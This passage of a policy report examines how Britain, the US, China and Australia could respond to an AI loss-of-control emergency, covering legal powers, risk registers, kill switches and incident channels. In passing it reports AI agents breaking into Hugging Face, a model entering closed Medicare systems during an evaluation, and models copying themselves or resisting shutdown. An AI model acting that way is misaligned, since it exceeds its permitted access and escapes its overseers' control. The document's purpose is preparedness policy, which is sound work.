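Britain assigns each kind of emergency to a lead government department, which plans for it and runs the response. The COBR Directorate in the Cabinet Office, named after the briefing rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, sits above the departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on its 2025 plan, the government formed the directorate in 2025 by merging its long-term resilience staff with its crisis managers. The government's crisis manual, the Amber Book, describes how the departments and the centre of government should work together. The Cabinet Office has strengthened its leadership role in emergencies that affect the whole system.

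The UK's arrangements should work better than the American ones if a misbehaving model moved from one sector to another. The lead department might change, from science to health to energy, but the same Cabinet Office officials would coordinate throughout. AI expertise is also less scattered than in the US. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology houses both UK AISI and the Central AI Risk Function, which it set up in autumn 2023. The House of Lords Library reports that the two coordinate work to reduce AI risks, including loss of control.

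It is harder to find out what the government would do in an emergency. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked the science department what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied by describing UK AISI's research and a funding programme of up to £27 million for work on alignment, meaning methods of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not mention a committee, a plan or an exercise, so the reply did not answer the question, though the government may have plans it prefers not to discuss.

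### AI in the risk registers

The government assesses the most serious dangers to the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. A lead department for each risk estimates how likely the event is over the next two to five years and how much damage it would do. The department also writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that planners consider plausible.

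The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July, a week before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control of AI was not among the seven risks it added. According to Defence Online (2026), the additions include cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, interference in the democratic process, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials monitor how AI affects the risks already listed, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

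The UK government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists AI as a danger in its own right. It covers 26 medium- and long-term risks under seven themes, from biosecurity to the economy. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, pointed to this analysis when a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament. He added that the science department's own AI risk register includes such scenarios.

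A departmental register lists loss of control, but it carries less weight than the national one, which emergency planners across the country use to decide what to prepare for. The chronic category suits gradual loss of control, but not an agent that breaks into a company over a weekend.

The government could reasonably reply that it plans for effects, and a water company does need much the same plan whoever attacks it. But the cause matters a great deal to the people trying to stop the attack. Under a plan for an ordinary cyberattack, officials would call the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, but they might not think to call the developer, who may be able to end the attack by switching off the model. The Cabinet Office's progress report describes a similar mistake in pandemic planning. Before Covid-19, the reasonable worst case was based on influenza, and planners have since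 widened it to cover all five routes by which diseases spread.

### Can ministers make an American company withdraw a model?

Suppose UK AISI learns at six o'clock on a Friday evening that AI agents are breaking into the control systems of several English water companies. The agents use a model that belongs to an American company and runs on servers in Virginia. Ministers want the company to withdraw the model by midnight.

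The government would start by phoning the company, and that might be enough. UK AISI already works with the main developers, and no company wants to be responsible for poisoned water. If the company disputed the evidence or wanted to wait for its own investigation, ministers would have to look for a legal power.

| Power | Whom it binds | Would it work here? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency regulations, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Anyone in the UK, including the company's British staff, data centres and internet providers | Yes, for use of the model in Britain; doubtful for servers in Virginia |
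| Directions under the Communications Act 2003 | Providers of communications networks and services | They could restrict a network for public safety or national security, but using them against one AI model would be new |
| National security notices, Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Telecoms operators in the UK | Perhaps, as a way to block traffic to the model |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Search services and sites where users share content, including foreign ones with links to the UK | Unlikely, since it concerns illegal content and harm to children |
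| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Parties to a takeover or a transfer of assets | No, because nothing is changing hands |

Emergency regulations are the government's best option. Attacks on several water companies would probably meet the test of serious damage to a region, the need would be urgent, and none of the other laws would clearly be enough. A senior minister could sign regulations that evening banning anyone from supplying the model in the UK. The company would probably obey, because it has British customers and may have a London office whose staff could face prosecution.

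But the ban would do little to help the water companies. It would stop people in Britain from using the model, while the agents could keep running in Virginia for a customer in another country, or without any customer. The ban might also hinder the defence if British security teams were using the same model to find the intruders.

To stop the agents, the regulations would have to apply in Virginia. A minister might try to extend them there, because Parliament can make laws about conduct abroad and emergency regulations can do whatever an Act of Parliament can. However, the part of the Act that allows regulations to apply beyond the UK's land mentions only the surrounding seas and the continental shelf, so a British court would probably conclude that they apply no further. Even if the court decided otherwise, an American court would not enforce a British criminal penalty.

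The UK's remaining option is to ask the US government to act. It could do so within hours, as it showed in June 2026, but its export powers have their own weaknesses, and it has no obligation to use them on behalf of British water companies.

If a model ran in a British data centre, ministers could order the building's owner to disconnect it. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, so many of the people who could carry out an order would be within reach of a British court. Part 2 therefore gives ministers plenty of legal authority over people and machines in Britain, but it cannot give them information that a company has not disclosed or a shutdown mechanism that nobody has built.

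### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that runs the Loss of Control Observatory, tried to fill these gaps in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published on 30 September 2025. Tommy Shaffer Shane wrote both this paper and the centre's earlier proposal on incident reporting. The paper contains 34 proposals, mostly for the AI bill that Labour promised in 2024 and still has not introduced.

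Shaffer Shane worried that ministers would turn to old laws in a crisis and find them useless. He told TIME that they might pull levers that were "not really attached to anything". The Friday evening example largely supports his concern, though the problem there is more the location of the company's servers than the age of the law.

The proposals follow Britain's approach to biological threats and have four objectives, which Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon summarised in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

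- Anticipation means getting information about threats from frontier AI, so that officials can assess risks and write scenarios.
- Prevention means proportionate risk management by both government and companies.
- Preparation means regularly testing how the whole of society would respond, with leading AI companies taking part.
- Response means strong legal powers to make companies act quickly during an acute incident.

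The centre wants the government to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. Outside the bill, the centre wants a national AI security strategy like the one for biological security.

The proposals answer the question about legal power better than the other four. Ministers would no longer have to draft regulations from scratch at short notice, and a company's lawyers would know in advance what the government could demand. The power to obtain information may be the most valuable of the three, since it could settle whether there is an emergency. Part 2 can provide such a power only after ministers have decided that an emergency exists.

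A bill would have to specify who in government should act. The science secretary is the obvious choice, with UK AISI as adviser, because the secretary's department has the staff who understand the models. The secretary would also need a duty officer to take companies' reports at weekends, when the office is closed.

The trigger for using these powers would need the most work. The centre's examples of AI disasters include a terrorist attack and the disruption of critical infrastructure, but by the time these happen, harm is already under way. For loss of control, Parliament could set a lower threshold for demanding information than for restricting access. A credible report that a model had resisted shutdown, or had accessed outside systems without permission, might justify an order to hand over logs, but cutting off millions of users would need evidence of serious danger.

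Shaffer Shane says the government might need to act within hours, and a reporting deadline should meet the same standard. The strategy would bring money and staff. The Biological Security Strategy of 2023 has dated commitments and regular progress reports, and Defence Online puts the funding for a new network of biosecurity centres at £1.83 billion, almost 70 times the maximum for the alignment research programme that Narayan mentioned. The comparison is loose, because laboratories for dangerous organisms cost more than grants to computer scientists, but it indicates how seriously a government takes a threat once it has a dedicated strategy.

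The centre addressed loss of control directly in *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, dated 3 February 2026, a day after it introduced the observatory. The two parliamentary questions about loss of control came less than three weeks later. By then the subject was a matter for the whole of government, and it still is. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, has since advised Andy Burnham's government in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*.

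### Why prepare for harm instead of regulating models?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop AI models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants something similar for Britain, including compulsory testing before release and powers for regulators to step in when a model poses serious risks. ControlAI, a campaign group, would go much further. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban the development of superintelligent AI and create powers to monitor and restrict the work leading to it.

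Shaffer Shane is more pessimistic. He told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want" and preparing for the consequences. The United States treats model regulation as hostile to its companies, and Britain has limited jurisdiction over them. A British ban on superintelligence, for example, would not stop anyone from building it in California.

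This argument is strong for a country in Britain's position, because exercises, backup systems and a staffed phone line would work without any foreign company's consent. They would still be useful if the danger came from a Chinese model or from one that anybody could download.

One weakness of preparing for the consequences is that it makes sense only if people can recover from them, which they could not do after what Apollo Research calls strict loss of control. Britain cannot prevent strict loss of control by itself, as Shaffer Shane might reply, but that is a reason to press for international rules as well as to prepare.

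The second is that the two approaches differ less than they seem to. A power to take a model off the market is a way of regulating models, even if ministers use it only once in ten years. The centre's prevention objective would also put risk management requirements on companies in ordinary times. American companies would not necessarily find a British emergency power more acceptable than a British testing rule, and some might find it less acceptable because a testing rule is more predictable.

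### A switch for data centres

Some MPs have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting important networks. The amendment would let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

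Ministers could probably already order data centres to shut down through emergency regulations, but the amendment would require operators to prepare for such an order. According to TechRound, operators would need technical systems that could carry out a shutdown and would have to take part in exercises. They would get notice where possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. After an incident, they would need monitoring and other safeguards before they could restart.

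This would help against a copy of a model that had rented a server in Slough, but not one in Virginia. It therefore complements the centre's proposals, which act on the companies. Neither fixes a gap in the bill's reporting rules. Under the bill as the government introduced it, incidents are classified by their impact, and the rules do not require reports to go to UK AISI. If an AI agent caused a failure at a power company, the regulator might record an ordinary outage, and UK AISI, which is best able to recognise the cause, would not see the report.

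The House of Lords Library describes another way to reach machines in Britain, proposed by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Cloud companies would be legally liable for AI systems that have escaped human control and are running on their hardware, which would give them a reason to look for such systems. This could work well for large providers, but a small hosting company might not know what its customers were running, and might avoid checking for fear of liability.

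### Could the review of the Act do the same job?

The government must review the regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act every five years, but has chosen to review the whole Act this time. The Cabinet Office asked for views between 14 July and 4 October 2026 and promised to respond within 12 weeks, by 27 December. It considers the Act robust and wants clear evidence for any change.

The review's three priorities are local resilience, the role of mayors, and whether to bring central government's own resilience arrangements under the Act. None is about AI, but the last matters for loss of control. The duties in Part 1 fall on local organisations such as county fire services, so the Act does not require the science department to plan for emergencies. If the review changed that, any department responsible for the risk of AI loss of control would have to assess it and write a plan, even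 if ministers had little interest in the subject.

The Cabinet Office also asked whether to add any organisations to the list of responders. Data centre operators would be a sensible addition to Category 2, alongside the utilities, and frontier developers with British offices might follow. They would have to cooperate and share information with emergency planners. The duty would be fairly weak, since it was designed for things like a water company talking to the local council. It would not let anybody order a shutdown, but it would establish who should talk to whom before the first emergency.

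Changing the Act would take another Act of Parliament, which could be as slow as an AI bill. Rewriting plans is quicker. Defence Online reports that the government is revising its classified "War Books", the plans for direct threats to the country, for the first time since 2004. It will also hold Operation ALBISTON SHADOW in 2027, the largest home defence exercise in decades, in which ministers and hundreds of officials will practise responding to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. Adding an attack by an AI system that nobody controls to the exercise, with a developer's security team taking part by phone, would take little extra work and would test the centre's main claim that ministers would lack the powers they needed.

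### Would American companies obey?

Parliament can pass laws that apply to foreign companies. The Online Safety Act, for example, covers foreign services with links to Britain and allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Enforcement depends on what the company has to lose. In October 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much less likely to defy a British regulator because they have offices, staff and paying customers in Britain.

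An order that reaches beyond Britain is a harder case. Early in 2025 the government reportedly used the Investigatory Powers Act to demand access to Apple users' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew the feature from its British customers instead of weakening it everywhere. American politicians objected that the order could expose Americans' data, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. An AI company would probably also withdraw its model from Britain and leave it running elsewhere. In the water example, that would address only the less important half of the problem.

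The US government might also retaliate. President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. In December 2025 his administration suspended a technology agreement with Britain during a wider trade dispute. Britain depends on American AI models, and a company that disliked a new British law could delay releasing its products there.

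That dependence also weakens the case for holding back, because Britain could lose access even if it antagonised no one. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers told MPs in July that the UK could not count on access to the most advanced systems. The next day, the Commons science committee published a similar warning about allies as well as rivals. A few weeks earlier, the US order on Fable 5 had cut off every British user, and the British government had no say.

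A British law could still do a good deal to avoid a quarrel. It could apply equally to every developer, including Chinese ones, require ministers to consult the developer's own government where time allowed, and limit orders to a model's use in Britain unless that government agreed to more. American officials who had just lived through the Hugging Face break-in might be more receptive to such a law than to a British order issued to an American company without warning.

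### Could ministers abuse the powers?

A minister with the power to restrict access to a chatbot in an emergency could be tempted to use it during a riot, or before an election if the chatbot was giving voters answers that embarrassed the government. Millions of people now use these models to find information, so switching one off affects free expression as well as commerce. Governments also tend to keep emergency powers once they have them.

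The alternative to a specific power is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, which would let ministers do far more. A narrow law could make misuse less likely by listing what ministers may order and on what evidence. It would also make Part 2 harder to use, because one of the conditions for using it is that existing law might be inadequate.

The safeguards in Part 2 would not automatically apply to the narrow law, so it would need its own. Parliament could copy the 30-day limit and the vote within seven days. It could also copy the right to go to the High Court from the data centre amendment, and add a duty to give written reasons, which Anthropic never got from the US Commerce Department. Judges can already strike down emergency regulations that breach human rights, and they should be able to do the same with an order to a company.

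Seven days is a long time to wait for a vote if an order has taken a widely used model offline by mistake. A shorter limit for that one power, perhaps 72 hours, would hardly hinder the government in a real emergency, because MPs who could see the harm would not need much persuading.

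## What have other countries and international bodies prepared?

China included AI in its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, 17 months before Britain published a risk register that left out loss of control. The plan lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take the plan's list as a sign that Chinese officials are seriously considering catastrophes. That may be right, but the listing does not specify what anyone should do in an emergency.

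### China's guide for generative AI

The detail is in a separate guide for companies that offer generative AI services. Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, released a draft of the guide in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

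The categories come from a national cybersecurity standard whose four levels are especially serious, serious, relatively serious and ordinary. China's emergency law uses the same four for floods and epidemics. The standard grades an incident mainly by the importance of the systems it affects, the losses and the harm to society. A model that had quietly copied itself to a few rented servers would therefore probably rank as ordinary. Gruetzemacher's rule for moving up a class has the same weakness.

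The guide also divides the work into the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law. Zhang and colleagues suggest additions to each.

| Phase | What AI companies should do under the guide | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in readiness before anything happens | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, with safeguards tied to each; sharing of threat information between developers; direct lines to government; standard tests |
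| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, with automatic checks of what goes into and comes out of a model | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; a watch for suspicious requests; cooperation between officials and computing providers to spot a model copying itself |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly on any emergency they identify | Suspending or restricting a dangerous model, including for the company's own staff; reports to regulators or the public |
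| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response | Investigations that don't assign blame; updated safeguards; regular rehearsals of past incidents and near misses |

### What is known about practice

The rapid spread of OpenClaw, a free framework for running AI agents, partly tested China's preparedness in early 2026. Chinese companies and local governments had rushed to adopt it, and central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. China's national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents in real time and shut down anything risky.

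The Chinese government can issue warnings quickly and control what its own offices install. It has not had to show that it can stop a model running on someone else's servers. Zhang and colleagues cite no exercise or emergency in which the guide was used, and they do not say which ministry would take charge of an escaped model. The guide is also advisory, so a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

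Chinese AI companies have disclosed little about their safety work. Seventeen of them signed safety commitments in December 2024, but a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Three Chinese companies promised at the May 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Western companies have a mixed record too, since eight of the summit's 20 signatories had broken that promise.

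### Safety policies as a condition of release

Zhang and colleagues mainly propose making developers adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to particular safeguards if its model reaches a given dangerous ability. American developers already write them, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one.

China could add the requirement to the process that companies must already complete before offering a model to the public. They must file documents about the model's training data and their monitoring plans, and the model must pass tests for 31 risks, such as forbidden content, discrimination and unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues would add a safety policy to the documents and catastrophic risks to the tests, perhaps using tests the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. The idea has some official precedent in a February 2024 draft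 of the standard, which told developers to pay attention to models that could copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons.

This would be fairly cheap, since the regulator, the paperwork and the power to refuse a release already exist. But the checks apply to services offered to the public, so a model in internal testing, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, could do damage before its developer filed anything.

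Companies can also rewrite their own policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put the policies into law. Even then, developers who set their own thresholds would have an incentive to set them high.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies mostly serve the first two phases. They compare AI with fire and say they are more interested in building codes than in fire escapes. Their most useful idea for an emergency already under way is for computing providers to cut off the hardware a spreading model needs. They don't say who could order a provider to do that, or how fast.

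### Australia's missing plan

*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's online journal, The Strategist, calls China the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis. This is generous to China, because its national plan contains little on AI. The article makes a stronger case against relying on cyber plans.

Australia's crisis framework assigns each kind of hazard to a minister and a coordinating department. AI is not on the list, so officials would probably treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident, the closest listed hazard. The cybersecurity minister would lead and the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate, under the Australian Cyber Response Plan. But the framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that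 helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these. The article argues that when a model escapes its operator and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's behaviour rather than from a compromised system.

On this account, a cyber plan would put the wrong minister in charge and bring in the wrong people. Those who could diagnose the problem work for AI developers, data centre operators and AI safety institutes, and most have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers.

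A real case partly supports this argument. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Entering a closed government system looks like an ordinary cyber incident under the Australian definition, so the cyber plan would have applied. Cyber officials could have closed the security hole, but they would have needed OpenAI to tell them why the model was there and whether it was still running, and the plan was not written with AI developers in mind.

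The definition itself fails only when a model does not break into anything, as in the biological weapons example or when a copy is on servers that somebody has paid for. Those cases have been rarer so far, but they include some of the worst.

The Strategist proposes listing AI as its own hazard, with a plan that sets out the possible responses, from rolling back a service to restricting access to a model, and who can authorise each. The government would meet the companies beforehand, rehearse with them, and arrange contacts abroad, especially in the United States. It would also review its critical infrastructure law to make sure it covers providers of high-end AI computing.

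The article is unusually practical for its few pages, but it gives no deadline or budget. It argues that the cybersecurity minister is the wrong leader but does not name the right one. Australia also shares Britain's main difficulty, because the developers and most of their servers are overseas. Until there is a full plan, an official could add the developers' emergency contacts to the existing cyber plan in a few days, which would have helped in the Medicare case.

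### Agreements drafted before a crisis

The London think tank Chatham House argues in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress on global rules for AI may become politically possible only after a crisis. It says governments should therefore have the documents ready when one comes.

It calls these "off-the-shelf" agreements. Governments would settle the scope, main obligations and wording in advance, while pressure is low, and leave the hardest arguments about enforcement and burden-sharing until later. The text would be modular, so that negotiators could pick the parts that fitted the crisis, and it would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Diplomats could start at the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance, or perhaps with Britain's planned Manchester Compact.

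The report's main example is a 2016 deal to cut back a group of refrigerant gases, which built on a draft that the United States had prepared years earlier. That shows a draft can become useful once the politics change, but the negotiation was slow and there was no emergency. Chatham House mentions a better precedent in passing, the nuclear safety conventions that followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, and within five months governments had adopted a binding convention on early notification that built on them. An agreement on AI incidents could follow the same path, beginning with voluntary guidelines on what to report and to whom.

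Chatham House also wants standing networks that connect technical experts and policymakers across countries, and it thinks the international network of AI safety institutes is the best place to host them. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. Allied countries could form rapid-response teams from the institutes' staff, as the World Health Organization does with doctors during outbreaks. Politicians would have private back-channels, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments would also hold domestic emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance, and courts could check their use.

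Chatham House bases this on three earlier crises. The 2008 financial crisis hit all the big economies at once, people understood how it spread, and central banks and the G20 were already in place to act. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in 2017, and informal contacts between experts worked well. But an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name, and the attack led to almost no new international rules. During Covid-19, governments argued about where the virus came from, and the World Health Organization had no power to make them cooperate.

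An AI emergency could easily look more like Covid-19 than like the 2008 financial crisis. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players could not agree on a response until they knew who was responsible, and a government whose company had lost control of a model would have strong reasons to dispute the evidence. This makes a crisis less likely to lead to a treaty and strengthens the case for the expert networks, which can establish what happened before politicians commit to an account. However, China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so a team from that network probably could not help with a server in Shenzhen.

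Like most of the think-tank proposals, these lack dates and budgets. Chatham House explains how to write an agreement in advance but does not draft one, so someone still has to choose the obligations.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up one of these back-channels. On 20 September, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. Xi arrived for a state visit three days after the talks.

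The published agreement between China and the United States to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" is one sentence long. It is part of the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' versions, and the American one differs mainly in using "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". Both statements also create a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by or in November.

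Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November, when he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents and said he expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not include an exchange on testing. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but this is separate from warning each other about accidents.

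EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, no public document specified who would staff the channel, which incidents either side must report, or what should happen after an alert. The published text therefore answers only one of the five questions, who acts, and only by naming two governments.

Older agreements could serve as models for the missing parts. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, through centres staffed day and night. An AI agreement could use the triggers in the international escalation framework described earlier, which do not require confirmed harm.

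The channel would be most valuable if an American model attacked Chinese systems, or the reverse. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A quick call could prevent that, but only if the other side believed it, and a government that had ordered a cyberattack could also call to blame a runaway model. To be believed, the caller would probably have to share something useful, such as the internet addresses the model was using or proof that the developer had shut it down. Companies and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give that to a rival. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information.

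The channel also depends on each country's domestic reporting rules, because a government can't pass on what it doesn't know. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended to realise that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a company in Hangzhou, the White House would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week, and a Chinese investigator who traced the attack to American servers could reasonably have suspected the US government.

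Even a well-designed hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology as the September summit ended, argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send each other test messages every hour.

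## Which recommendations have the US and UK adopted?

No national law in the United States or the United Kingdom requires an AI developer to prepare for loss of control, report it or stop a model when it happens. Both governments have still taken some action in most of the areas covered by the think-tank reports, usually through voluntary agreements or existing powers.

In the table, "law" means a legislature passed the measure, and "executive action" means ministers or officials acted under existing powers. A company can leave a "voluntary arrangement" without a legal penalty. "Announced only" covers promises a government has not yet carried out.

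| Recommendation | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Voluntary arrangement: early access to models for hacking tests (executive order, 2 June 2026). Announced only: a system for companies to warn of breaches (Super Intelligence Force, October 2026) | Executive action: UK AISI (November 2023), which also funds the Loss of Control Observatory |
| Reporting | Executive action, since repealed: order of 30 October 2023, revoked 20 January 2025. State laws in California and New York | Announced only: prompt incident reports under the Manchester Compact (30 November 2026) |
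| Access to companies | Voluntary arrangement: government testing agreements (since August 2024); private auditors under the White House Accord (29 September 2026) | Voluntary arrangement: testing by UK AISI (since November 2023) |
| Response plan | Announced only: revised playbooks (AI Action Plan, July 2025) | Nothing found for loss of control; general planning duties (Civil Contingencies Act 2004) |
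| Exercises | Voluntary arrangement: two CISA exercises on AI security incidents (2024) | Announced only: Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, a general home defence exercise (2027) |
| Halt power | Executive action: export control directive (12 June 2026), withdrawn 30 June | Nothing found for AI; general emergency regulations (Civil Contingencies Act 2004) |
| Risk register | Law: Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (December 2022), with an assessment in October 2024 | Executive action: Chronic risks analysis (2025) lists AI; the National Risk Register (July 2026) leaves out loss of control |

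### The American reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came closer to creating a national reporting duty than anything the US government has done since. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security. Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their safety tests.

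The order dealt with loss of control directly. Its definition of such a model listed three example dangers, including the ability to evade human control through deception. Until the government wrote fuller guidance on testing, companies also had to report any results on whether a model could copy itself.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty after less than 15 months. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and undo anything that held back American AI.

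The reporting duty might not have helped much in the summer of 2026 even if it had survived. OpenAI had its clearest warning on 27 June, so a report on that quarter's tests would probably have reached Washington after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Officials might still have learned from it which company to contact.

### The White House Accord

Twenty months after the repeal, President Trump asked the companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

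1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

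The first layer is broader than many of the think-tank proposals and bills because it covers models still in training. As written, it would have applied to OpenAI's agents from their first messages to one another. But the reports go to the company's own board, and nothing goes to CAISI or CISA under any of the four layers. The accord may therefore help a company notice a problem sooner without helping the officials who would have to respond.

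The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for auditors just by hiring one. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators at work, so the other four companies probably have the most to do to meet these deadlines.

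Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws, but at the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

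Outsiders also cannot see how the accord fits with the government's own testing. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president on 9 September to publish the confidential framework for reviewing models under the June executive order.

### What Congress has ordered

Congress has assigned its most direct planning for very advanced AI to the Pentagon. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the defence secretary to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI systems more advanced than any that exist, and for limiting their risks, and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It covers only AI that the armed forces might use.

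The previous year's act addressed a narrower danger, making it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This is one of very few safeguards in either country's statutes against people handing over control to AI.

The nearest American equivalent to a risk register entry is an older law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess events that could set back civilisation worldwide. RAND's assessment, published in October 2024, covered AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The act also calls for a strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it. These would be useful after a severe loss of control, but the act doesn't make anyone responsible for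 preventing one.

### An institute without powers

The UK chose to build expertise first and legislate later. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, and at the Bletchley summit that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, now usually called UK AISI. The institute was created by administrative decision, not by statute, so it cannot compel companies to act.

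Leading companies agreed at the summit to let governments test models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the institute had still been unable to access some of these models by 2024, and a committee of MPs wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused. Access has improved since then but still depends on the companies' goodwill.

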